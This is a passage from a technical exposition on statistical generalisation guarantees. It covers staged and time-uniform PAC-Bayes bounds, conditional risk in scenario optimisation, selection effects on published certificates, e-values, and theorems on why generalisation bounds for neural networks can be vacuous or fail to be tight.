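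| Emails needed for a gap of 0.05 | 100-bit filter | 1,000-bit filter |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case plan | 139,000 | 139,000 |
| Length known in advance | 14,500 | 139,000 |
| Doubling from 5,000, δ halved each time | 20,000 | 160,000 |
| Check after every email, δ divided over all sizes | 18,500 | 144,000 |
| Check after every email, time-uniform bound with η = 0.2 | 14,500 | 139,000 |

For this target, a team that doesn't know the description length in advance needs no extra emails, but it has to retrain the filter repeatedly. The last two rows are calculated for retraining after every email. A team that retrains after every 1,000 emails would overshoot by at most 1,000 emails.

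The choice of η limits how small the bound can be at other sample sizes. With η = 0.2, the bound cannot fall below 0.025, however many emails the team collects. At 58,000 emails, the bound for a 100-bit filter is 0.031, while a bound for that sample size alone would be 0.025.

Chugg and colleagues dismiss dividing δ over all sample sizes as too loose, but *More PAC-Bayes bounds* says that methods like Ville's inequality save only a logarithmic factor. Judging by the table, which view is right depends on the size of the KL divergence. Dividing δ requires about 3% more emails for the 1,000-bit filter and 28% more for the 100-bit filter. For a fixed filter tested on held-out emails, the divergence is zero, and dividing δ would raise the number of emails needed for a margin of 0.05 from 600 to about 4,000.

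Some PAC-Bayes bounds become looser when made time-uniform. Chugg and colleagues' time-uniform version of the Seeger–Langford–Maurer bound is looser than the original by a constant factor and an added term that grows like ln ln t, where t is the number of examples. At a million examples, ln ln t is only 2.6. They also give a version that is as tight as the original but holds only for sample sizes at or above a minimum chosen in advance.

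Staged checks also work for estimating a mean. Mnih, Szepesvári and Audibert, in *Empirical Bernstein Stopping*, base their stopping rule on bounds that account for the observed variance, so a quantity that varies little needs fewer samples. More recently, *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies staged checks to AI systems that adjust how much computation they use on a question. It proves one bound that covers every sample size and every posterior, so an analyst can keep collecting calibration data and changing the chosen policy until the certificate is good enough. The same bound applies to the amount of computation the policy uses.

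### Learning the size from earlier problems

Some applications require solving nearly the same problem repeatedly, such as replanning a robot's path around moving obstacles. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* describes how to learn the right number of scenarios from earlier rounds. After each round, the method evaluates the risk of that round's solution. It then estimates the number of support constraints that best fits all the risks so far, and puts that number into the advance formula to choose the next sample size.

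If the true number of support constraints is always the same, the sample size eventually stays within one scenario of the smallest sufficient size. The method doesn't have to count support constraints and, unlike the incremental method, can reduce the sample size later.

The guarantee is weaker, though, because it holds only over the long run and not for any particular round. In the experiments, the goal was a risk of at most 10% in at least 90% of rounds. The method achieved this or came very close in most of the problems, including path planning with obstacles whose positions drifted over time. It fell short on a problem where the number of support constraints varied widely from one sample to the next.

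Evaluating the risk can also take far more data than solving the problem. In two of the experiments, estimating the risk to within 0.025 took 10,000 extra scenarios per round. That is reasonable if a simulator produces scenarios cheaply and the optimisation is slow, but it would be far too expensive for a team that pays $12,000 per scenario.

### Forecasting from the learning curve

Many people choose a sample size by extrapolating the learning curve. They train on a few small samples, measure the error on held-out data, fit a curve such as a power law, and read off the size at which the error should be low enough. The forecast is for the actual learner on the actual distribution, so it doesn't have to allow for worse cases. On the census data that Elomaa and Kääriäinen used, other researchers had found with a learning-curve method that about 8,000 examples were enough, even for larger decision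 trees, while the Rademacher method required 60,000.

But the forecast is reliable only if the curve has the assumed shape. In the earlier example with 999 rare words, the expected error is about 3.0% after 5,000 emails and 1.8% after 10,000. A power law through these two points predicts that the team needs about 61,000 emails to reach 0.5%. The true curve is exponential, so 23,000 would be enough. The forecast can also be too optimistic. If 1% of the labels are random, the error levels off at about 0.5%, but a power law fitted to the early part of the curve will predict that it keeps falling below that level.

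No confidence parameter covers these mistakes, because the small samples can't rule out a later change in the curve's shape. A team can still use the forecast to plan its stages. If the forecast is 20,000 emails, the team can assign most of δ to a stage of that size and keep the rest for larger stages. A bad forecast then wastes money or time, but the certificate stays valid.

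## What the confidence level means when the bound is random

Suppose the team obtains a certificate of 0.164 for its ten-word blacklist at 95% confidence. The blacklist's true error is a fixed number, so the certificate is either true or false. The 95% describes the procedure that produced the certificate, which gives a false one on at most 5% of the samples the team might have drawn. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2024) explains confidence intervals the same way. If researchers repeat a study many times, their 95% intervals contain the true value in about 95% of the studies.

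People usually want to know how likely a particular certificate is to be false, which the confidence level does not measure. The earlier filter with a true error just above 10% gets a certificate of 10% or less on about 5% of samples, and every one of those certificates is false. The procedure still meets its 95% guarantee over all samples, but that guarantee is of no use to someone who sees only the certificates of 10% or less.

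The usual theorems are *unconditional*, meaning that they limit the probability of failure over all possible samples. A *conditional* guarantee would limit that probability among only the samples that share an observed feature with the one drawn, such as the value of the bound.

### One support constraint, high risk

The wait-and-judge bound depends on the number of support constraints, but its confidence level is not conditional on that number, so finding one support constraint does not by itself justify concluding that the risk is probably low. Garatti and Campi (2023) proved in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that no useful conditional guarantee of this kind exists without further assumptions. Their counterexample is the problem with U-shaped and V-shaped curves described earlier, in which finding one support constraint means that the risk is at least the share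 of V-shaped curves.

Suppose we draw five curves, each equally likely to be a U or a V. The solution has one support constraint if all five are Us (probability 1/32) or exactly one is a V (probability 5/32). These samples have a total probability of 18.75%, and on all of them the risk is at least 50%.

The table shows what happens as the share of V-shaped curves changes.

| Share of V-shaped curves | Chance of finding one support constraint | Risk when this happens |
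|---|---|---|
| 20% | 73.7% | at least 20% |
| 50% | 18.75% | at least 50% |
| 78% | 1.0% | at least 78% |
| 90% | 0.05% | at least 90% |

As the share of V-shaped curves approaches 100%, the risk in the last column does too. So for samples with one support constraint, no upper limit below 100% on the risk can hold for every distribution. Drawing more curves makes such samples rarer, but the risk on them stays just as high.

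The wait-and-judge theorem is still correct. For five curves and δ = 0.05, it limits the risk to 77% when there is one support constraint. If 78% of the curves are V-shaped, this certificate is false every time it appears, but it appears on only 1% of samples. In general,

P(high risk and few support constraints) = P(high risk, given few support constraints) × P(few support constraints).

The theorem keeps the left-hand side small. If the first factor on the right is close to 1, the second must be small, so when the risk is high, an observation that makes it look low must be rare. For example, if 20 curves are drawn at random from a population in which 90% are V-shaped, the chance of finding only one support constraint is about two in a billion billion.

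Garatti and Campi conclude that unconditional guarantees are suited to judging and comparing algorithms, while judging one particular solution requires a conditional guarantee.

### What a mild prior adds

If someone draws 20 curves and finds one support constraint, either the problem usually has one, or most curves are V-shaped and an extraordinary coincidence has occurred. To dismiss the coincidence, they need some belief about how plausible the first explanation was beforehand. A full prior over data distributions would be very hard to write down, but Garatti and Campi showed that a prior over how the number of support constraints is distributed is enough.

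Let p be the unknown probability that the problem produces h support constraints. Let b be a limit, valid for every distribution, on the probability of finding h support constraints together with a risk above ε. A simple choice is

b = (N choose h)(1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ʰ.

This is the union bound used earlier for sample compression, applied to the (N choose h) possible sets of support constraints. The probability of finding h support constraints and a risk above ε is at most b, and it is also at most p. It follows that

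P(risk > ε, given h support constraints) ≤ (average of min(p, b)) / (average of p),

where the prior determines both averages. The right-hand side is small if the prior gives enough weight to values of p well above b.

A very small prior probability can be enough. Suppose an analyst with 20 curves considers only two possibilities, that 90% of curves are V-shaped or that none are, and gives the second a prior probability of one in ten million. After finding one support constraint, the analyst can be 95% sure that the risk is below about 27%. An analyst who had been certain that no curves were V-shaped would get almost the same figure, because the probability of finding one support constraint if 90% of curves were V-shaped is far smaller than one in ten million. Only an analyst who gives the second possibility no weight cannot set a limit below 90%.

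The prior matters more when the number of support constraints could take many values. Garatti and Campi consider 2,500 scenarios, 10 observed support constraints and a uniform prior. With 10 variables, the probability that the risk exceeds 1% is at most 0.23%. With 1,000 variables, this limit is 94%, almost no assurance. The prior now spreads its weight over 1,001 possible counts, so observing exactly 10 was unlikely anyway, and chance becomes a plausible explanation. But for the larger problem, the probability that the risk exceeds 1.5% is at most 0.14%, so raising the risk threshold by half a percentage point is enough to restore high confidence.

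They also tested the method on a collection of 68,040 images, each described by 25 numbers. They took 500 images at random and found the most compact box containing them all. The risk is the probability that a new image falls outside this box. There were 13 support constraints, and a uniform prior led to a strong belief that the risk was below 7%. They then repeated the experiment 10,000 times and looked only at the runs with 13 support constraints. The risks in those runs agreed with the conditional bound.

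A prior can come from the counts found in similar problems. Without such experience, Garatti and Campi suggest the uniform prior but leave open the philosophical question of what justifies it. One sample can't show whether the prior was reasonable, so a customer who rejects the supplier's prior has only the unconditional guarantee.

### Publishing only the best certificates

The difference between the two kinds of guarantee matters most when someone selects certificates by their value. Suppose 1,000 teams each test a filter on their own 2,000 emails and calculate a certificate at δ = 0.05. About 50 of the certificates may be false. If a magazine publishes only the 60 lowest, most of those it publishes could be false. For example, if all the filters have a true error just above 10%, the certificates differ only by chance, and the false ones are those that came out too low, so all 50 or so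 would be among the 60.

If the filters differ in quality, some certificates are low because the filter is good, and selection does less damage. *Adjusted Bayesian inference for selected parameters* (2008) describes a simulation with 100,000 unknown quantities, each with a 95% interval. As expected, about 95% of the intervals (95,089) contained the true value. But of the 932 intervals for quantities selected because their effects looked large, only 610 did, so about 35% were wrong. The failure rate can reach 100%. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (2022) gives the example of a researcher who reports intervals only for vaccines that seem to work. If none of them works, every interval she reports is wrong.

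In 2005, Yoav Benjamini and Daniel Yekutieli proposed a correction for selecting R of m independent results, which is to recalculate each selected interval with δ multiplied by R/m. On average, the share of reported intervals that are false is then at most the original δ. If 60 of 1,000 certificates are selected, δ drops from 0.05 to 0.003, and the Hoeffding margin for 2,000 emails rises from 0.027 to 0.038.

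This protects someone who uses all 60 filters, but not someone who picks the best of them. *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems* (2017) points out that the remaining errors concentrate among the highest-ranked results. In the example with equally good filters, about three of the 60 corrected certificates would be false, and these would be the three lowest. To protect a reader who picks the best filter, the magazine needs a union bound over all 1,000 certificates, which raises the margin to 0.050.

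### Choosing among certificates for one model

A single team can create the same problem. If it tests one filter on 20 separate held-out sets and reports only the lowest certificate, the chance that the certificate is false can be as high as 64%. Dividing δ by 20 solves this, provided the 20 includes every certificate the team calculated, even those it discarded. A customer usually cannot check that count.

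Description-length bounds can instead account for the choice by adding bits to the description. Lamb and colleagues rounded their safety judges' corrections to different numbers of bits and kept the version with the tightest certificate. Recording which of K versions they chose takes log₂ K bits, rounded up, so they added one bit when choosing between two versions and three when choosing among five. Dividing δ by K has almost the same effect, because it adds ln K to ln(1/δ), the same amount that log₂ K bits would add before rounding.

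The correction for choosing among K versions is small because it grows slowly with K. A choice among 1,000 versions adds 10 bits. For an 80-bit description, this raises the limit on the gap by about 0.01 with Egida's 792 examples, and by less than 0.001 with the 300,567 in BeaverTails.

Some choices require no correction because the theorem covers all the options. The bound that Lamb and colleagues use contains an adjustable constant and holds for all its values simultaneously, so they can pick the best value after seeing the data. An older bound by Olivier Catoni holds for one value fixed in advance, so trying several would require a correction. Lamb and colleagues kept δ at 0.05 throughout.

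### Choosing the confidence level afterwards

Adjusting δ after seeing the sample can make the stated confidence misleading. Suppose a team wants to certify that its filter's error is at most 10%. It claims this with 99% confidence if the data support that, and otherwise with 95% confidence if they support that. If the true error is just above 10%, the team makes a false claim at 99% confidence on about 1% of samples and at 95% confidence on about another 4%.

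Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, analyses the equivalent problem for statistical tests. His measure amounts to counting each false claim as 1/δ, so a false claim at 95% confidence counts as 20 and one at 99% as 100. If δ is fixed in advance, the average count is at most 1. For the team that chooses δ after seeing the data, it is 0.01 × 100 + 0.04 × 20 = 1.8. If the team always claims the highest confidence the data allow, the average is infinite.

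Weighting errors this way makes sense because people take bigger risks when they are more confident. Grünwald gives the example of a health authority that can vaccinate everyone over 60, everyone over 40 or the whole population. If the vaccine doesn't work, the losses are 20, 100 and 500. The authority wants an expected loss of at most 1 in that case, so it requires confidence levels of 95%, 99% and 99.8% for the three programmes. But if it picks the largest programme allowed after seeing the result, its expected loss is 2.6. With more programmes, the expected loss can grow without limit.

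Koning shows that requiring at most 1% of all claims made at 99% confidence to be false is too strict to be useful. The only method that meets this requirement for every way of choosing the level never makes a claim unless the level allows 100% error. Garatti and Campi found a similar problem for support constraints.

A workable alternative is to require only that the average count be at most 1, however the team chooses δ. A test can meet this requirement by using an *e-value*, a non-negative number calculated from the data whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis being tested is true. The test rejects the hypothesis at level δ if the e-value is at least 1/δ. A false rejection's count, 1/δ, is therefore never more than the e-value, so the average count is also at most 1. Koning also proved the converse, that every test with this guarantee comes from an e-value.

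The gambler's capital used earlier for time-uniform bounds is an e-value. For a filter tested on m held-out emails, it gives

true error ≤ held-out error + η/8 + ln(1/δ) / ηm,

where the team has to fix η in advance but may choose δ after seeing the result. The table uses 2,000 emails and the value of η that is best for δ = 0.05, which is about 0.11.

| δ | Margin if δ is fixed in advance | Margin if δ is chosen afterwards |
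|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.027 |
| 0.01 | 0.034 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 0.042 | 0.045 |

Choosing δ afterwards seems to loosen the bound very little here because the middle column uses Hoeffding's inequality, whose proof already relies on the same capital. The difference is larger when compared with exact calculations. For the mean of normally distributed data, Grünwald finds that intervals based on e-values are about 1.4 times as wide as the standard 95% intervals. The exact binomial bound for held-out data does not allow δ to be chosen afterwards.

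The guarantee is also only an average over all the claims the team might have made. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) states that the expected ratio of the error probability to the chosen error level is at most one. Claims made at 99% confidence can still be false far more than 1% of the time.

### Selection with an advance bound

An advance bound has the same value on every sample, so a lucky sample can't lower it. If 1,000 teams each train a blacklist on 10,000 emails, they all have the same limit of 0.187 on the gap at δ = 0.05. Their certificates still differ because each team adds its own training error. A lucky sample can make that error misleadingly low, so publishing the lowest certificates would again favour the false ones.

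In scenario optimisation the training error is always zero, so the whole certificate is known before the sample is seen. Suppose 1,000 grid operators face the same distribution of demand, and each sets its capacity from its own 1,000 days. Each certifies a risk of at most 0.30% at 95% confidence. About 50 of these certificates are false, and they look the same as the true ones.

The false certificates do differ from the others in capacity. An operator whose 1,000 days happened to include no very high demand builds too little capacity, so the false certificates belong to the 50 or so operators with the smallest and cheapest systems. If a regulator recommended the 60 cheapest systems as models of efficiency, most of them would have a risk above the certified limit.

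## How tight a bound computed from the sample can be

A bound computed from the sample can be valid but far too large to be useful. Bazinet and colleagues evaluated two existing bounds that apply to a trained network without modifying it. For a CIFAR-10 network with a test error of 5.8%, a bound that depends on the size of the weights was 3.8 × 10²¹%. The other bound, which divides the space of images into cells, was 90.6%, about the error rate of guessing among ten categories. For an MNIST network with a test error of 0.5%, the cell-based bound was 86.6%.

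A bound that is much too large can still be useful for comparing networks. If it were always a trillion times the true error, it would rank them perfectly. The cell-based bound is nearly the same for an easy task and a hard one, so it isn't useful for comparison either. Held-out bounds can be tight and rank networks well, but they don't explain why the networks generalise.

### A good classifier with a vacuous bound

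In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) constructed a problem in which a linear classifier generalises well but uniform convergence cannot show it. A few coordinates of each input carry a weak signal about the label, which is +1 or −1. The other D coordinates contain only normally distributed noise. The learner takes one gradient step per example, which amounts to adding the training inputs labelled +1 and subtracting those labelled −1.

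With n = 1,000 examples and D = 1,000,000 in Nagarajan and Kolter's scaling, the signal in a new input contributes 4 to the score in favour of the correct label. The noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1, because it is unrelated to the noise in the training inputs. The classifier therefore gets about 4 in 100,000 new inputs wrong. On a training example, the noise contributes about 32 in favour of the correct label, because the weights contain that example's own noise, so the training error is zero.

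If we reverse the sign of all the noise in the sample and keep the signals and labels the same, the score for each example becomes about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every one wrong. The noise is symmetric, so this reversed sample was exactly as likely as the original.

With δ = 0.05, a uniform convergence bound can fail on up to 5% of samples, but these must be the same samples for every predictor. On every other sample, the error of each predictor in the class must differ from its true error by no more than the bound. For at least 90% of samples, this must hold on both the sample and its reversal. The classifier learned from such a sample has almost no true error but misclassifies every point in the reversed sample, so the bound must be close to 1.

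Shrinking the class doesn't help, because the argument uses only classifiers that the learner outputs and that have a tiny true error. Bounds that give each predictor its own value fail in the same way on most samples. For example, the margin bound described earlier is about 2 here however large the sample is, because the length of the weight vector grows in proportion to √n, which cancels the √n in the bound.

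Bartlett and Long (2021), in *Failures of Model-dependent Generalization Bounds for Least-norm Interpolation*, point out that the reversed-sample example rules out only bounds on the absolute difference between training error and true error. The reversed sample makes a good classifier look bad, whereas an upper bound on true error only has to rule out bad classifiers that look good. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge this limit but reply that existing techniques all bound the absolute difference, including PAC-Bayes bounds, which look one-sided. They know of no easy way to make these techniques truly one-sided.

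They found the same effect in a network trained to tell apart points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1. As the sample size n grew from about 4,000 to 65,000, the test error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. They then moved each training point to the nearest place on the other sphere and switched its label. The network got all of these new points wrong, although they were as likely to be drawn as the original sample.

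Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that large networks often learn a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities around the training points. These irregularities hardly affect predictions on new inputs, but they make uniform convergence fail. The argument does not rule out useful bounds for networks trained with explicit regularisation.

### Bounds that grow with the sample

Nagarajan and Kolter began by training five-layer networks on MNIST samples of different sizes. They updated the weights after every example and stopped once the network classified 99% of the sample correctly by a fixed margin. The test error fell in proportion to n^−0.43, where n is the sample size. Two well-known norm-based bounds, which multiply together measures of the size of each layer's weights, grew at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, making the sample 16 times as large divides the test error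 by 3.3 and multiplies the bounds by at least 6.6.

The norm-based bounds divide by √n, but the weights grow enough with the sample size n to more than offset this, so the bounds rise as the sample grows. The distance of the weights from their starting point grew at least as fast as n to the power 0.4. A VC bound is vacuous for such networks, but it falls as the sample grows. The norm-based bounds behaved better with larger training batches, so the growth depends partly on how the network is trained.

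### Bounding a simpler predictor

In the linear example, setting all the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with only a few weights, which is just as good and easy to certify. Nagarajan and Kolter note that such a bound does not fully explain why the original classifier generalises. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, reply that one can apply uniform convergence to a simpler *surrogate* predictor and account for the differences separately. On average over samples,

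gap of the original = gap of the surrogate + (true error of the original − true error of the surrogate) + (training error of the surrogate − training error of the original).

Uniform convergence needs to bound only the first term on the right. A good surrogate has a higher training error than the original but a much smaller gap.

In one example, the inputs are strings of bits, and the label depends on whether more than half the bits are ones. The learned predictor is wrong only on training inputs with every bit flipped. With 100 bits and 1,000 examples, such inputs almost never occur. Uniform convergence still fails, because the sample made up of these flipped inputs was just as likely to be drawn as the original, and the predictor gets all of it wrong.

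The surrogate discards the first 20 bits of every training input and fills them in at random each time it classifies an input. On the sample of opposites, its error rate is about one in a million, compared with the original's 100%, because it makes an error only if all 20 random bits match. The two have the same true error on average. Negrea and colleagues' bound on the original's average gap is then about 0.014.

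They also studied linear regression with more weights than examples. Here the surrogate is the predictor the same learner would have produced from noiseless labels. Nobody can construct it from real data, because that requires knowing the true relationship between inputs and labels. The analysis shows that uniform convergence can be part of an explanation but does not give a certificate. Bazinet and colleagues' certificates, described earlier, split the error in a similar way, but one can train their surrogate and measure the disagreement.

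### Bounds that use only the learned model

Bartlett and Long proved a result about *least-norm interpolation* that does not depend on uniform convergence. In this setting, a linear predictor has more weights than there are examples, so many weight vectors fit every label exactly, noise included, and the learner picks the shortest. For some distributions, this predictor is still close to the best possible.

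Their theorem covers every bound whose only inputs are the learned predictor, the sample size and δ, provided that the bound is valid for a broad set of distributions and that doubling the sample never increases it by more than a constant factor. For any such bound, there are ordinary-looking distributions on which the gap between the predictor's squared error and the lowest achievable error shrinks like 1/√n. Yet for most sample sizes, the bound on this gap stays above a fixed constant with probability at least one half.

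The proof compares two situations that produce the same predictor. The first uses a fixed list of 2,000 inputs drawn from a normal distribution. Every example takes its input at random from this list, with fresh noise in the label each time. A sample of about 1,386 examples will contain about 1,000 different inputs, of which about 693 appear exactly once. For each of those, the predictor returns the one noisy label in the sample. Its expected squared error there is twice the lowest achievable, because the noise in the stored label adds to the noise in the new one. These inputs make up about 35% of the list, so the predictor is clearly bad.

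Merging the repeated inputs and averaging their labels does not change the least-norm predictor. The merged sample looks exactly like about 1,000 examples from a second distribution, in which inputs are normally distributed and never repeat. Bartlett and Long chose the noise in this distribution to match that of the merged sample. The predictor does well on the second distribution because new inputs almost never resemble the ones whose noise it fitted.

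A valid bound has to be large in the first situation. The second has the same predictor, and only the sample size changes, from 1,386 to 1,000. The condition on doubling prevents the bound from dropping sharply between these sizes, so it is also large in the second situation.

This argument does not cover bounds that also use the sample, because only the first sample contains repeated inputs. A tight bound may still not exist, since the lack of repeats alone does not prove that a predictor is good. Bartlett and Long think it likely that a wider variety of bounds must sometimes be loose. They also note that the sample in these regression problems gives a very poor picture of how the inputs vary, and this variation determines whether fitting the noise does harm.

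### No bound is tight for every learner and distribution

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, allow the bound to use the sample. They call a bound *tight* if it is close to the true error with high probability, and *uniformly tight* if this holds for every learner and distribution. If the hypothesis class contains a perfect predictor, as in their main results, a uniformly tight bound exists exactly when the true error is *estimable*, meaning that a single formula can calculate it to within a small ε from the sample and the learned predictor, for every learner and distribution.

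The blacklists from earlier show why this can be impossible. Suppose each email contains one of 1,000 equally common words, and coin flips decided which words are on the true blacklist. A sample of 500 emails leaves about 607 of the words unseen. One learner returns a particular blacklist whenever it fits the sample, and by luck that list is the true one, so its error is 0. Another learner correctly marks the words it has seen and flips a coin for each of the rest, so its error is about 30%.

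Both learners fit the sample perfectly, and both blacklists look like coin flips, so one cannot tell from the sample and the blacklist which learner was used. A bound valid for the guessing learner must therefore be about 0.30 for the lucky one as well. An estimate of 0.15 would be off by 0.15 in both cases. Gastpar and colleagues prove more generally that if the sample size is at most half the VC dimension, no formula can reliably come within 1/8 of the true error.

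Held-out emails would distinguish the two blacklists, because the lucky one classifies them correctly and the guessed one doesn't. The theorem does not apply to held-out bounds, because they use examples the learner did not train on.

Knowing the learner can also help. If we knew that the first learner always prefers one fixed blacklist, its training error would be a reliable estimate of its true error. But Gastpar and colleagues show that even complete knowledge of the learner may not be enough for a tight bound if the learner is good at learning some of the possible rules.

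In their example, an input is a list of whole numbers from 0 to 10, and the label is the remainder when a weighted sum of them is divided by 11. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. The learner prefers a subset of the rules that is just large enough to fit almost any sample of the given size. If the true rule is in the subset, the learner usually finds it and has no error. If not, it usually finds a wrong rule that still fits the sample perfectly, and its error is about 0.91. The samples look alike in both cases, so any estimate of the error computed from the sample will, for some true rules, be off by at least 0.45 with probability at least 0.4. Choosing between 0 and 0.91 by coin flip would be only slightly worse, since it would pick the wrong value half the time.

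These theorems are compatible with the non-vacuous PAC-Bayes certificates described earlier, so a valid certificate of 0.10 is as trustworthy as before. In the settings they cover, the theorems rule out a bound that is low whenever the true error is low. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that anyone who proposes a bound state the distributions or learners for which it is tight. They acknowledge that others may not consider uniform tightness important, since one can often check directly whether a bound is tight for a particular trained model.

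### Which learners admit tight bounds

Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Which Algorithms Have Tight Generalization Bounds?*, consider a known learner and require tightness only on average over a given collection of distributions. They show that a tight bound exists if the learner is sufficiently stable, meaning that removing many examples hardly changes its loss. This is because removing a batch of examples, retraining and testing on that batch gives a held-out estimate for a predictor whose loss is close to the original's.

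Unstable learners may have no tight bound. For a class of large VC dimension d and a sample of at most √d/10 examples, there is a set of rules that makes error hard to estimate. If a learner always picks a rule from this set that fits the sample, every estimate of its error is off by at least 1/4 with probability at least 1/6, over a suitable collection of distributions.

With a VC dimension of 26 million, the smallest of the upper limits for the digit networks mentioned earlier, the theorem covers samples of only up to about 500 examples, while those networks were trained on 55,000. The case of samples between √d and d remains open. Gastpar and colleagues also relate whether a tight bound exists to the conditional variance of the learner's loss. If the true error can still vary widely once the sample is known, no formula can estimate it accurately.

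### Comparing networks instead of bounding their error

Even a vacuous bound could help to choose between networks if it ranked them correctly. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks with different settings and calculated over 40 measures, some from theorems and others from experience. To avoid being misled by settings that affect both the measure and the generalisation gap, they compared networks that differed in only one setting and checked whether the measure and the gap moved in the same direction.

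Almost all the bounds were vacuous. PAC-Bayes measures and some measures of *sharpness* (how much the training loss rises when one perturbs the weights) ranked the networks fairly well, but many norm-based measures did not.

A measure of generalisation can do well on average over many comparisons and still fail consistently for a particular change in training. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Gintare Karolina Dziugaite, Alexandre Drouin and colleagues, tested whether a measure could predict which of two networks had the smaller generalisation gap, and whether it could predict the size of the gap for a single network. How reliable a measure appeared depended strongly on the experimental conditions.

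More recent tests have found further problems. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 network on pictures of clothing and found that its path norm, which combines the products of the weights along every path through the network, could change greatly while the test error barely changed. On small samples, the path norm was about 100,000 with one standard optimiser and about 0.1 with another, Adam, at the same learning rate. Reducing Adam's learning rate tenfold brought it back to at least 100,000.

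They also proved that in networks with normalisation layers, one can make the weights grow enormously during training without changing any prediction. A measure that depends on the size of the weights can therefore take almost any value for the same predictor. A well-regarded PAC-Bayes measure was less sensitive to such choices, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, the clothing pictures and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' errors differed widely.

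Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, repeated the comparison with blurred or otherwise degraded test images. Bounds that assume training and test data share a distribution do not apply to such images, but a measure might still help to choose a network. They scored each measure by the network chosen with it, from 0 for the smallest drop in accuracy between training and degraded images to 1 for the largest. The best measures, including sharpness, scored about 0.13 to 0.14. Accuracy on ordinary held-out images scored 0.18, which is within the margin of error of the best measures, and random choice scored 0.39. For one type of network, when only the learning rate varied, many measures did only slightly better than chance or did worse than chance.

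### Certifying without explaining

Zhang and Louis also examined the tight description-length bounds of Lotfi and colleagues. The compressed networks' training error was large, and it rose towards their test error as the sample grew. The complexity measure barely changed with sample size or between MNIST and CIFAR-10. Zhang and Louis conclude that the bound mostly measures how well the compression worked, rather than explaining why the original network generalises.

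A certificate with this limitation is still valid for the compressed network, and not every description-length bound has the limitation. In the experiments of Qiu and colleagues described earlier, the description grew longer as the model overfitted.

Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound that Louis helped to develop. Its prior is the distribution of predictors that a network produces with random weights, and its posterior is the same distribution restricted to predictors that fit the sample perfectly. The KL divergence is ln(1/P), where P is the probability that a random network fits the sample. If P is e⁻⁵⁰⁰ for 10,000 examples, the bound on the error at δ = 0.05 is about 5%. Harder tasks and noisier labels make P smaller and the bound larger. On two-category versions of the three image collections, the bound was close to the actual errors and ranked the collections correctly.

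One can estimate this bound after collecting the data but before training. Calculating P exactly is impractical, so Zhang and Louis approximated it with a simpler statistical model. The bound covers a random network that fits the sample, not the network that training produces. It also has the same value for every optimiser and learning rate, so it cannot explain why some ways of training give better networks than others.
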